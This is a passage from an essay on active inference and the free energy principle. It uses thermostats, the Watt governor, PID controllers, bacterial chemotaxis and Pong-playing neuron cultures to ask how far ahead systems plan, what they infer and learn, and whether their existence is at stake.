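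In the first experiment, ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents each made 100 attempts at a T-shaped maze with the goal in the left arm. Each attempt allowed three moves, with four possible actions per move, giving 4³ = 64 sequences to compare. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each action did. All the action-aware agents failed in the first six attempts. From the 33rd attempt on, they all reached the goal, apart from a few failures. The action-unaware agents reached this level at the 36th attempt and made a few more mistakes overall.

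The second experiment used a 3 × 3 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agents made 180 attempts of four moves each. They had 256 possible sequences of moves to compare, six of them optimal. The action-aware agents first reached a 100% success rate at the 37th attempt, and the action-unaware agents at the 38th. Both rates then dropped below 50% in some attempts, with sharper falls for the action-unaware agents. From about the 60th attempt, both rates mostly stayed above 60%.

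With ten agents of each kind, a single failure changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so the small differences in learning speed mean little. The mazes also made actions fairly easy to infer, because the agents saw their exact position and each action had a fixed effect. An agent that had learned these effects could usually tell from a move which action had caused it. Not knowing its actions would probably handicap an agent more if its senses were poorer. Even in these mazes, action-unaware agents needed much more computation. To interpret its past, an action-aware agent updates one set of beliefs about where it has been, while an action-unaware agent updates one for every action sequence, up to 256 in the grid.

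The early failures also show that how far ahead a system looks is separate from how much it has learned about what to expect there. On their first attempt at the T-maze, the agents already looked three moves ahead and compared 64 sequences, but the comparison was of little use because they had not yet learned what their actions did.

### Several scales instead of a ladder

Corcoran and colleagues place the threshold for cognition at the comparison of alternative actions. They say that if this is wrong, it would be better to treat cognition as continuous with simpler forms of regulation along a single dimension. The threshold is useful because a system that compares no actions has no temporal depth to measure. But neither account is complete, because systems on each side of the threshold also differ from one another in several ways that can vary independently.

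The three imaginary bacteria can be ranked only because each keeps the abilities of the one before. An animal could plan three steps ahead in a maze without a slower level in its model, and slime mould can learn a rhythm without planning. The planning horizon and the number of policies compared can also vary independently. A navigation program may compare three routes that each take an hour, while a chess program examines millions of sequences a few moves long. With four actions at each step, there are 64 possible sequences of three steps but about 1.1 trillion of twenty, so a planner that looks far ahead usually has to ignore most of its options.

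Instead of assigning a single grade, a judge can fill in the last column of this table.

| What to record | How to find out | Creature with a day clock | T-maze agent | System being judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether action depends on comparing predicted consequences | Change a prediction or the value of an outcome, and see whether the action changes | No | Yes | |
| Horizon, in steps and clock time | Delay a consequence until it no longer affects the present choice | None | 3 steps; no clock time specified | |
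| Policies compared in one decision | Inspect the mechanism, since behaviour may reveal only some of them | None | Up to 64 | |
| Timescales tracked | Disturb a fast signal and a slow rhythm separately | 2 | 1 | |
| Learning | Change what a cue or action leads to, and time the adjustment | Over many days | Over about 35 attempts | |

If the answer in the top row is "no", the system is mere and the next two entries are "none". The last two rows still apply, so slime mould gets a different description from a pendulum clock, which learns nothing. An entry can also be "unknown", which is different from "none". For example, an observer who has only seen an animal follow a familiar route may not know how many other routes it considered.

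The horizon is measured in two units because a step may last a millisecond or a month. It extends only as far ahead as the predictions that affect the system's choice. If the factory program calculated the machine's condition for the next ten years but based its decision only on this week's figures, its horizon would still be a week.

One system is clearly ahead of another only if it does at least as well in every row and better in at least one. Often neither is clearly ahead: the factory program compares two futures but relies on a forecast that somebody else wrote, while slime mould may compare none but can learn a new rhythm from three dry spells. Combining the rows into a single score would require weights, which depend on what the judge needs to know. The horizon matters most for predicting whether a system will accept a loss now for a gain next month, and learning matters most for predicting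 how it will cope when its surroundings change.

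## Fourth step: asking whether the system's own existence is at stake

Whether a system's own existence is at stake is a separate question from how far ahead it plans and how quickly it learns. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead, but losing a game does not damage it. A bacterium may only compare the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment before, yet if it swims into poison it may soon die.

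In 2018, Kirchhoff and colleagues conflated how far ahead a system plans with whether its existence is at stake. They wrote that survival is "premised on having a generative model with a particular temporal thickness", such as the stretch from now until an animal is or isn't swimming. But how far ahead a system looks when choosing is separate from how its choices affect its own existence. The two would go together only if everything that had to act to stay alive also had to plan, and a lizard's reflex to seek warmth keeps it alive without any planning.

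Self-evidencing is supposed to concern a system's own continued existence, so it matters whether that existence is at stake. Each win gives a chess program more evidence for its prediction that it will win, but the program would last just as long if it always lost.

### Processes that keep each other going

Enactivists think living things have something at stake because of how they are organised. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, define autonomy by two conditions, operational closure and precariousness, and show how to check for them. An investigator lists the processes relevant to a system and draws an arrow from one process to another if the first "enables" the second, meaning that the second depends at least partly on the first continuing. A network is operationally closed if every process in it enables at least one other member and depends on at least one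 other member.

Suppose that process A enables process B, B enables C, and C enables A. These three processes form a closed network. If another process, E, also enables A, but nothing in the network enables E, then E is outside the network, just as the sun is outside a plant's network. A closed network can therefore still depend on outside processes. The network is precarious if its processes would run down without the others that enable them. A process may survive losing one of its enablers, but not all of them.

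A cell meets both conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange brings in the material that metabolism and the membrane need. A pebble on a beach does not meet both, because the processes that affect it do not form a loop. Moving water carries it against other stones, which wear it down, but this wear does nothing to keep the water moving or the stones in place.

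A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wax rises up the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour supplies the heat. Each process stops if the others do, so the flame seems to satisfy a definition that van Es and Kirchhoff intended to separate living things from non-living ones. An enactivist might reply that a flame builds no membrane, but the general definition doesn't require one. Van Es and Kirchhoff treat the ability to regulate exchanges with the environment as optional for an autonomous system, but the flame is a reason to require it.

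### Adaptivity and the source of norms

The flame lacks what Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the capacity to notice and counter a drift towards the limits of viability. Under his full definition, which Kiverstein and colleagues quote, a system needs this capacity only "in some circumstances", and has to use it only when its states come close enough to the boundary. The system can reverse a dangerous tendency completely or just bring it closer to one that leads away from the boundary, as long as future states don't reach the boundary "with an outward velocity".

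For example, suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls to zero. With 10 units left and a loss of 2 an hour, it has five hours to live. If it swims less and cuts the loss to 0.5 an hour, it has moved the tendency closer to recovery and gained another fifteen hours. If it finds sugar and starts to gain 1 unit an hour, it has reversed the tendency. Another cell with 10 units that is already gaining energy doesn't need to do either. A regulator that responded only to the size of the store would treat the two cells alike, so it would not be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. The phrase "in some circumstances" matters because an adaptive cell can still meet conditions that it cannot survive.

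Enactivists derive norms from this organisation. A precarious network has to let in what sustains it and keep out what would break it up, so some exchanges are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer wants. A river that rounds a pebble does the pebble neither good nor harm, except by an observer's standards. An adaptive organism also acts on the difference between good and bad exchanges. Bacteria, for example, swim towards compounds they can metabolise and away from substances that inhibit their metabolism.

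In *Life is precious because it is precarious*, Froese (2017) makes the stronger claim that life matters to an individual because the individual must constantly create the conditions of its own existence. He concludes that a meaningful perspective depends on the possibility of death.

The argument about norms gives a clear sense in which a bacterium makes a mistake when it swims into poison. It is much harder to get from "sugar is good for the bacterium" to "sugar matters to the bacterium". People who agree that sunlight is good for a tree may still disagree about whether anything matters to the tree. Froese accepts that his answer "will not satisfy those searching for a functionalist or logical solution", meaning people who expect meaning to follow from what a system's parts do, whether or not the system can die. An investigator can find out whether a system's survival depends on what it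 does and whether it acts accordingly, but no experiment that Froese or his critics have proposed would settle whether anything matters to the system.

### Living things that change what they are

Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that the free energy principle, as it then stood, was incompatible with this picture of life. They objected mainly to its assumption of a non-equilibrium steady state, in which a system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings while the probabilities of its states stay the same. Such a system can move through many states, but after a disturbance it gradually returns to the same expected set and eventually loses all trace of the disturbance.

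Organisms have histories in a stronger sense, because the variables and laws that describe them can change, as well as the values of the variables. Wing angle, for example, can't be normal or abnormal for a caterpillar, because that variable doesn't exist until the caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer have this kind of change in mind, and they find it in embryos, in learning skills and in forming habits. They also argue that adaptivity itself requires such changes, because a system can avert a drift towards death only by altering the conditions that produced the drift.

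This last step needs more argument. A cell that swims more slowly when its energy is falling alters a condition of its own motion, but a modeller can include swimming speed as another variable, with a fixed rule for how it changes. The probabilities of the enlarged model's states may then stay constant. The critics foresaw a similar reply, that an organism switches among routines within one lifelong steady state. They answered that all its activities would then have to be routine, and learning to drive is not. This is a good answer, but it makes the objection depend more on development and learning than on adaptivity.

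The version of the theory that defines boundaries by whole histories requires fixed laws but not a steady state, so it suits a growing caterpillar better than one turning into a butterfly.

Kiverstein and colleagues list Froese and Taguchi's *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019) alongside this objection, but its central argument is different. Froese and Taguchi agree that things have meaning for living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. But they worry that in a fully deterministic system the dynamics already settle everything that happens, which leaves nothing for meaning to affect. They conclude that an artificial agent would need some indeterminacy in how it interacts with its environment. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, they also hold that an organism exists as a result of what it does, which isn't true of a simulated agent.

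The point about existence is more convincing than the one about determinism and doesn't depend on it. A programmer can make a simulation unpredictable by adding random numbers, but this doesn't put the simulated agent's existence any more at stake. A cell would still die if it stopped feeding, even if its chemistry were wholly deterministic.

### Patterns that never settle, and habits

Kiverstein and colleagues, including Froese, agree that adaptivity involves transitions to new patterns but deny that free-energy models rule these out. They appeal to metastability, in which the parts of a system tend both to coordinate and to act independently, with neither tendency dominating. Two people walking together, for example, may fall into step, drift out of it and fall in again, returning to the same few patterns without settling into any of them. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that an agent needs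 such dynamics to balance using what it knows against exploring, since exploration temporarily raises free energy and breaks up existing patterns. They suggest that the rigid cycles of obsessive-compulsive disorder show what happens when this flexibility weakens.

Metastability explains how a system avoids getting stuck, but not where a new pattern comes from. The two walkers could always walk in step or out of step, whereas a child who learns to walk acquires a pattern that wasn't available before. Kiverstein and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models of adaptive active inference with metastable dynamics.

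They also defend the steady state as an idealisation. A system may violate the assumption for a time and still conform to it on average, so they consider it a "literalist fallacy" to demand that organisms have every property of the model. They give the same reply to Aguilera and colleagues, who found that the theory's assumptions require symmetrical exchanges with the environment. Idealisations are normal in science, but a modeller has to know when they fail. Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge that the steady state holds for organisms only approximately or over limited periods, and they give a butterfly fresh from its cocoon as an example of extreme change. A biologist might safely assume a steady state when modelling a caterpillar over an afternoon, but not over a whole summer.

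Kiverstein and colleagues treat habits as a second kind of self-maintenance. Someone who smokes every morning strengthens the neural, muscular and environmental arrangements that make smoking likely the next morning. The habit and these arrangements depend on each other, so they form a closed network. The network is also precarious, because a habit dies out if it isn't practised. They call this organisation "sensorimotor autonomy". It appeals to engineers because building a robot that acquires habits is easier than building one that metabolises. Situations would be good or bad for such a robot depending on whether they helped sustain its habits.

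But the example of the smoker also shows that a claim about stakes has to name what is at stake. If the smoking stops, the habit ends and the person is likely to live longer. Similarly, a robot that acquired habits would have patterns of behaviour that could end while its body was in no danger.

### What the models leave out

Van Es and Kirchhoff try to build a statistical model that captures the difference between a cell and a pebble. They give each process in a closed network its own Markov blanket and draw another around the whole network. If process A enables process B, then A's active states largely determine B's sensory states. As long as A behaves normally, B receives its expected input and its surprisal stays low.

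Van Es and Kirchhoff acknowledge several limits of their model. Nesting doesn't distinguish life, because a shingle beach also consists of things with blankets inside a larger thing with a blanket. Coupling doesn't distinguish it either, because coupling runs both ways and can be destructive, whereas enabling may run one way and has to be supportive. The model also makes networks too fragile. If one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive highly surprising input and are likely to stop too, and the failure spreads until nothing is left. Real organisms have reserves, so a person who loses one kidney can live on the other. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can reproduce a "limited version of autonomy", and they leave the rest to future simulations.

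Kiverstein and colleagues improve on this by saying that A enables B when A's active states keep B within the states it needs to remain viable. They claim that a system that engages in adaptive active inference will produce itself if all its components enable one another in this way. However, two playing cards propped together also keep each other in the position they need to stay standing, and neither card makes or repairs anything. Adding the ability to choose among predicted futures would not change that, because a system can choose well without making its own parts. Kiverstein and colleagues describe their argument as informal and schematic, and leave others to turn it into concrete models.

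They also raise a difficulty for their main example, the simulated bacterium that compares running with tumbling. It has no material body and takes in no food, so it may model autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. They offer it as a demonstration of sensorimotor autonomy only, not biological autonomy. Even that claim seems too strong, because a programmer who chooses an agent's preferences in advance has not shown that a habit sustains itself.

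### Two robots and a charger

Suppose two robots have the same planning software. One runs on a battery and has to visit a charger. The other draws its power from a cable in the ceiling and earns a point whenever it touches the charger, but gets no other benefit from it. Both plan ten minutes ahead and go to the charger equally often. An experimenter might find no difference between them by watching their choices, but could find one by interfering with the charger.

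| | Robot that must recharge | Robot that earns points |
|---|---|---|
| The charger loses power but still awards points | Stops when its battery is empty | Carries on as before |
| The charger works but awards no points | Carries on as before | Learns to stay away, and keeps running |

Only the first robot has its continued activity at stake. Its moving and charging even form a small closed network, because it has to move to reach the charger and charge to move. But its motors and circuits don't depend on that network. If its battery runs out, a technician can recharge it a year later and it will start again, whereas a starved cell breaks down into its surroundings and can't be reassembled by adding sugar. A robot that had to spend its charge repairing its own corroding joints would be closer to the cell.

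Having something at stake is also different from having survival as a goal. Suppose the second robot now runs on a battery instead of a cable, but still plans only for points. It can earn 3 points by staying near the charger for the rest of the day, or 5 by making a trip that will leave it stranded with a flat battery, so it makes the trip. Similarly, a salmon may swim upstream to spawn and die there. An investigator therefore can't infer a system's goals from what would destroy it, or vice versa.

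Whether self-evidencing requires stakes depends on what the term means. Hohwy's definition applies to anything that persists, so it doesn't require them. A fuller sense does, because evidence for a system's model must also be evidence that the system will go on existing. If the robot on the cable stops receiving points, its observations become improbable under a model that expects points. Its surprisal rises, but it runs exactly as well as before. In a cell, a long enough run of improbable observations about its energy supply means that the cell is dying.

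This fuller sense requires more than having something at stake, because a candle flame can go out and does nothing to prevent it. The system must also respond to its own drift towards the limit, which an experimenter can test by changing how fast it drifts. Suppose the battery robot is half an hour from its charger with 20% of its charge left. On a smooth floor it uses 1% every two minutes, so its charge will last forty minutes and it can get back. On thick carpet it uses 1% a minute, so its charge will last only twenty. A robot that always turns back at 20% will be stranded on the carpet, while one that also responds to how fast its charge is falling will turn back earlier.

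## Thermostats, governors and single cells

A thermostat runs equally well in a cold room or a warm one, so it has less at stake than a robot that must recharge. But it is a good first case for the four steps because we can work out every quantity by hand.

### A thermostat with and without a forecast

Suppose a thermostat's generative model gives the room temperature, T, a normal distribution with mean 20° and variance 1. If we ignore sensor noise, free energy equals surprisal, which exceeds its minimum by ½ × (T − 20)². In a room at 17°, the excess is ½ × 9 = 4.5 nats. The thermostat switches on the heater, and as the room warms to 18° and then 19°, the excess falls to 2 and then 0.5.

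A thermostat can accurately be described as performing active inference, but a switch that closes whenever the sensor reads below 20° would produce the same behaviour. The thermostat doesn't represent future temperatures or compare heating with not heating, so its active inference is mere rather than adaptive.

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, doubts that it is useful to describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if two thermostats both had to call for heat before the heater came on, or if the heater could start only once an hour. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback loop can answer quickly, but someone who thinks of it in terms of prediction would struggle. This is a fair point about convenience, but the description can be inconvenient and still true.

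The controller might also have a forecast that a cold front may cool the room by 3° in the second hour. The heater adds 1° an hour. The controller compares leaving the heater off for both hours with leaving it on for both.

| | First hour | Second hour | Total cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front arrives, heater off | 20° | 17° | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| Front arrives, heater on | 21° | 19° | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
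| No front, heater off | 20° | 20° | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| No front, heater on | 21° | 22° | 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5 |

If the front is certain, the controller preheats the room, accepting a small error now to avoid a larger one later. A controller that looked only one hour ahead would leave the heater off.

Preheating acts before an error arises, which is one sign of foresight, but a timer set for the same hour would do the same. We can distinguish a timer from a controller that compares the two schedules by varying the forecast. If the front has probability p, leaving the heater off costs 4.5p on average and leaving it on costs 2.5 − 1.5p, so preheating is better only when p is above about 42%. The controller should therefore stop preheating when the forecast drops to 30%, while the timer would still preheat.

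A controller that passes this test is adaptive in a very small way. It still never acts to gain information, because neither schedule would reveal anything about the weather. It can't detect that its heater has weakened, because a programmer supplied the heating rate of 1° an hour. It is also not harmed when the room gets cold.

Byrnes similarly distinguishes implicit from explicit prediction. A thermostat "predicts" 20° only in that it tends to bring the temperature to 20°, whereas a weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. He complains that writers on the free energy principle often conflate the two, and the word "prediction" loses most of its meaning if it covers both.

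### The Watt governor as an agent

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin on a spindle geared to the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made the device famous as a model of how cognition might work without internal representations, because it controls the engine's speed without calculating a response from a measurement.

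Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed that active inference can describe it anyway. They treat the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its arms, ψ, and acts by opening or closing the valve. Its generative model has two parts:

ψ = x + noise

rate of change of x = −α × (x − ψ₀) + noise

According to this model, the observed angle is a noisy reading of a hidden state x, which returns to the value ψ₀ at a speed set by α. Free energy then consists mainly of two squared errors, one for each line. If α is very large, the agent's estimate of x stays fixed at ψ₀, whatever the arms are doing. Only action can then reduce the remaining error, and it follows the rule

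rate of change of action = −c × (ψ − ψ₀)

where c is a constant. Newtonian mechanics gives an equation of the same form for the speed of the flywheel when the engine is close to equilibrium. The engine therefore moves as though the governor were minimising free energy.

Baltieri and colleagues warn against taking this literally. They point out that one could equally call the engine the agent and the governor its environment, and conclude that a theory that fits almost any system may explain little about cognition.

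Their equations support the warning in two further ways. The constant c is a product that includes the precision of the governor's "senses" and the rate at which it acts on errors. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the engine's motion unchanged, so that precision can't be determined by measuring the motion. The governor's "preferred" angle also depends on the load on the engine, rather than being set inside the governor. In the mechanical equations, cos ψ₀ equals the load divided by a constant, so a heavier load changes both the preferred angle and the speed at which the engine settles. Doubling the load lowers that speed by about 29%, which would be odd if the governor were an agent defending a goal.

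*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) concludes that the governor *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, but does not *have* one. It also proposes that attributing a model to a system should lead to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. The active inference account of the governor fails this standard because it reproduces what the mechanics already implied.

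### Where a controller does its inferring

Most industrial controllers are more elaborate than a thermostat or a governor. More than 90% of them use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or a version without the derivative. If e is the gap between the target and the reading, the output is

k₁ × e + k₂ × (the sum of past e) + k₃ × (the rate of change of e)

The first term responds to the present error. The second builds up until it cancels a steady disturbance, such as a headwind slowing a car. The third damps oscillations. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the controller's gains.

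Baltieri and Buckley (2019) derived this formula from free energy in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*. They gave the agent a linear model in which the world quickly settles at the target, made its prior much stronger than its sensory evidence, and assumed that every action changes position, velocity and acceleration equally. That last assumption is physically wrong, but the agent needs only a rough idea of what its actions do. The gains are then precisions, the inverse variances the agent assigns to its readings and their rates of change.

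They simulated a cruise control with a target of 10 km/h. When an external force hit the car after 150 seconds, the controller soon restored the car's speed. They then let 20 simulated cars adjust their own gains by reducing free energy. The cars recovered from the force with less accumulated error than before, though their speed fluctuated more in normal driving. This partly answers Byrnes, since engineers often tune gains by trial and error and the derivation gives them a principled method. *Predictive Coding* (2021) adds that the equivalence makes PID control's hidden assumptions explicit, which could help engineers extend it.

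But the inference in this derivation is strange, because the agent's "belief" about the world hardly responds to the world. If a thermostat's prior of 20° has 99 times the weight of its reading, then in a room at 17° its best estimate of the temperature is (17 + 99 × 20) / 100 = 19.97°. The heater comes on because the estimate stays wrong. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a controller of this type that reaches its target although its estimates of position and velocity are very inaccurate.

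A controller with an integral term does infer something, however. Suppose a room loses 2° an hour through an open window. The controller stores a number, starting at 0. Each hour it sets the heater to add the stored number of degrees plus whatever the room is short of 20°, and then adds half of the next shortfall to the stored number. The room falls to 18°, then recovers to 19°, 19.5° and 19.75°, while the stored number rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. Once the room is back at 20°, the stored number equals the hourly heat loss, which can't be determined from the room's temperature alone.

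This number meets the three conditions for crediting a system with inference. It carries information that the present reading lacks. It changes roughly as Bayes' rule requires, because the best estimate of a slowly drifting quantity from noisy measurements also eventually moves by a fixed fraction of each new error. And if someone resets the number to 0, the heater stops compensating and the room cools.

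In Baltieri and Buckley's derivation, the agent's action accumulates past errors, while the variable they call its belief stays close to the target. Relying on the labels in the equations would therefore lead a reader to look for the inference in the wrong place. Changing each state and observing the effect is a better way to find it.

Work by Da Costa and colleagues makes the labels even less informative. They show that when a system with a Markov blanket stays at a steady state, its active states look as if they perform a form of PID control. The gains are by-products of the steady state, so nobody needs to have built a controller and no part of the system needs to store an accumulated error. They illustrate the blanket with a bacillus and suggest that bacteria's control-like behaviour emerges in this way. Biologists know enough about bacteria to check which mechanisms they contain.

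### How a bacterium steers

*Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a run of about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new direction. The cell reaches food by extending the runs that happen to be taking it towards higher concentrations, because it cannot aim.

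To do this, the cell compares the present with the recent past. Macnab and Koshland showed this in *The gradient-sensing mechanism in bacterial chemotaxis* (1972), using *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with more or less attractant. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to follow, yet the cells swam smoothly after an increase and tumbled after a decrease. Segall, Block and Berg later measured this memory in *E. coli* and reported in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) that a cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it.

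The memory is chemical. When attractant binds to the cell's receptors, an enzyme attached to them produces less of the signal that makes the motors turn clockwise, so tumbles become rarer. A slower process then adds methyl groups to the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and the strength of the signal reflects the change since then. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi and colleagues identified this mechanism as integral feedback, in which the methyl groups correspond to the stored number in the heated room.

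The methyl groups also affect what the cell does. Mutants that can't add them hardly ever tumble, and mutants that can't remove them tumble almost constantly. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, in *Optimal noise filtering in the chemotactic response of Escherichia coli* (2006), calculated how quickly the system should respond to separate real changes in concentration from random noise, and their result agreed well with published measurements. It is therefore reasonable to say that the cell infers whether its surroundings are improving.

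Nothing in this chain represents the consequences of a tumble. *Born to act* argues that bacteria cannot defer an action because signals from their receptors pass directly to the motor. The methyl groups change how strongly the cell responds to a given signal, but they don't let it delay its response.

### Three verdicts on one cell

Kirchhoff and colleagues count every living thing as adaptive, which would include *E. coli*. Corcoran and colleagues put a creature loosely based on *E. coli* at the bottom of their scheme, but they leave open whether real bacteria can do more.

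Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated chemotaxis with agents that minimise expected free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues use this simulation as their example of adaptive active inference, and note that chemotaxis is often given as a leading example of adaptivity. Chemotaxis may be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, but that sense does not require the cell to predict the results of its actions.

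### A simulated bacterium that plans

At each step, the simulated bacterium of Tschantz and colleagues senses only whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can run forward one unit or tumble into a random orientation, and it prefers to face up the gradient. It begins with random beliefs about what running and tumbling do and has to learn their effects.

Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One group of agents minimised expected free energy, which here combined reaching preferred observations with learning about the effects of actions. A second pursued only preferred observations, a third sought only information, and a fourth acted at random. They produced 300 learned models for each strategy and length of training. They tested each model by placing an agent 400 units from the source and letting it act for 1,000 steps. All agents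 minimised expected free energy during the test, so any differences came from what they had learned.

The agents that had sought both information and their goal learned fastest and consistently finished close to the source. Those that had sought only information or acted at random also learned to climb the gradient, but took longer. The purely goal-directed agents barely improved with training. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of their models failed to produce chemotaxis, which Tschantz and colleagues defined as getting more than 50 units closer to the source. Every model from the other three groups produced it.

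One of the failed models contained the false belief that tumbling was more likely than running to keep the agent facing up the gradient. The agent therefore tumbled continually and never gathered the evidence that would have corrected this belief. An agent that also valued information started from a similar false belief and tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn from tumbling, so it tried running and discovered its mistake.

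The most successful agents, which combined seeking information with pursuing a goal, had less accurate models of the world as a whole than agents that sought only information or acted at random. They learned mainly about running up the gradient, which is what they needed to know. The other agents learned more about what happens when a bacterium runs the wrong way.

The simulation is good evidence about how planners should learn, but it only weakly supports the claim that a bacterium plans. *E. coli* does not appear to have the problem that the simulation solves, because a newly divided cell inherits the machinery of chemotaxis and does not need to discover what running does. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* treats chemotaxis as active inference carried out by molecules, and it also holds that evolution sets the cell's priors and that the genome encodes them.

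The simulated agent also senses the direction of the gradient relative to the way it is facing, whereas a real cell has to swim for a while and compare concentrations. It plans only one step ahead. Tschantz and colleagues divided the weight of its preferences by ten to keep them in the same range as the value of information, so the balance between the two was partly their choice. They say they do not offer the model as a realistic account of bacteria, although they cite some evidence that bacteria use models.

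The planning becomes hard to detect once learning is over. Suppose the agent has learned that running up the gradient keeps it facing upwards 95% of the time, that running down the gradient turns it upwards 5% of the time, and that tumbling leaves it facing upwards half the time. When it compares the two actions, it will favour running if it faces up and tumbling if it faces down. Two fixed rules would produce the same behaviour, and the chemistry of *E. coli* provides something close to them. The planner would behave differently from the rules only if the outcomes of the actions or the agent's preferences changed.

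### Bacteria that prepare for what comes next

Some bacteria act before a need arises. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, the temperature rises before the oxygen runs out. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie found that warming alone makes the cells turn down genes for using oxygen (*Predictive behavior within microbial genetic networks*, 2008). Mitchell and colleagues found a similar link between sugars (*Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, 2009). *E. coli* in the gut meets lactose before maltose, and lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose. Maltose does not switch on the genes for digesting lactose, which is what we would expect if the link prepares the cell for the usual order of events.

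Both groups then studied bacteria in conditions where the preparation no longer helped. Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew bacteria in conditions where warming came before a rise in oxygen, and the link between the two responses weakened in fewer than 100 generations. Mitchell and colleagues found that bacteria that had spent about 500 generations with lactose and no maltose had largely lost the early response.

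The early responses faded only over many generations, as mutants that did not waste effort on them replaced cells that did. The lineage adapted, but each cell's response to warmth was still set by its genes. Slime mould, which can pick up a new rhythm within hours, is a better candidate for learning within one lifetime.

### Neurons that play Pong

Cultured neurons are harder to classify, because they come from animals that plan, but the neurons themselves have no body or surrounding brain. Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was. Activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up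 or down.

After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the neurons a brief, regular pulse, while a miss brought four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. Neither was a reward in the ordinary sense, but Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free energy principle that the neurons would reorganise themselves to avoid input they could not predict. In 399 sessions, including controls, they compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen. The cultures sustained longer rallies in the later period. The cultures did not improve when a miss brought silence instead of random stimulation, or when the game gave no feedback at all.

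The improvement was real but small, and the cultures remained poor players. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of predictability, because the irregular stimulation after a miss was also twice as strong as the pulse after a hit and lasted forty times as long. A simpler explanation is that each miss disrupted the connections that had just been active, while each hit left them alone, so patterns of activity that produced hits tended to survive. This would not require the neurons to predict anything about the paddle. Shahaf and Marom's *Learning in networks of cortical neurons* (2001) had already shown that cultures can learn to produce a chosen response if the experimenters stop stimulating them as soon as it occurs.

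In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci and colleagues objected to the vocabulary of Kagan and colleagues' paper. Kagan and colleagues had used "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. That definition would arguably cover a cruise control that adjusts its own gains.

Later work gives stronger evidence of inference than of planning. Isomura and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, stimulated cultures of rat neurons with patterns produced by two hidden sources. Over repeated sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. A free-energy model fitted to the early sessions predicted how the network would change in the later ones. This was a risky prediction, of a kind missing from the account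 of the Watt governor. But the neurons could not act on the sources, so the experiment could not show whether they compared actions.

Khajehnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Biological neurons compete with deep reinforcement learning in sample efficiency in a simulated gameworld*, found that cultures of neurons improved at Pong more than several learning algorithms did with the same small amount of experience. This comparison concerns the speed of learning, and a system can learn quickly without working out what its actions will lead to.

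An experimenter could look for such predictions by changing the value of an outcome away from the game. After training, the experimenter could disconnect the paddle and repeatedly give the culture the regular pulse that used to follow a hit, each time with a burst of random stimulation right after it. The culture would then play again with all feedback switched off. If it had been moving the paddle because it predicted the pulse, it should immediately hit the ball less often than a culture that had received the same pulses and bursts unpaired.

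### Where each system falls

| System | Placement | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Mere; infers nothing | A stored forecast that alters when it switches |
| Controller with a forecast | Adaptive over two hours; nothing at stake | The heater keeps to its schedule when the chance of a cold front drops |
| Watt governor | Mere; infers only in an observer's description | An added part that estimates the coming load and moves the valve first |
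| Controller with an integral term | Mere; infers a steady disturbance | Its output changes when it receives news of a later disturbance |
| *E. coli* | Mere; infers recent change; its existence is at stake | A single cell learns to tumble in rising concentrations after running has stopped paying off |
| Cultured neurons | Provisionally mere; infer and learn | Play changes at once when the value of an outcome changes |

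*E. coli* can be placed with more confidence than the neurons. Biologists have traced the signal from its receptors to its motors, and the known chemistry explains how it steers without assuming that it compares possible futures. Nobody has a comparable account of what several hundred thousand connected neurons do between a stimulus and a movement of the paddle. The cultures might contain predictions that no experiment has yet been designed to find. Unlike the bacterium's survival, theirs does not depend on their choices, because laboratory staff supply the nutrients they need however badly the cultures play.

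## Reinforcement-learning agents

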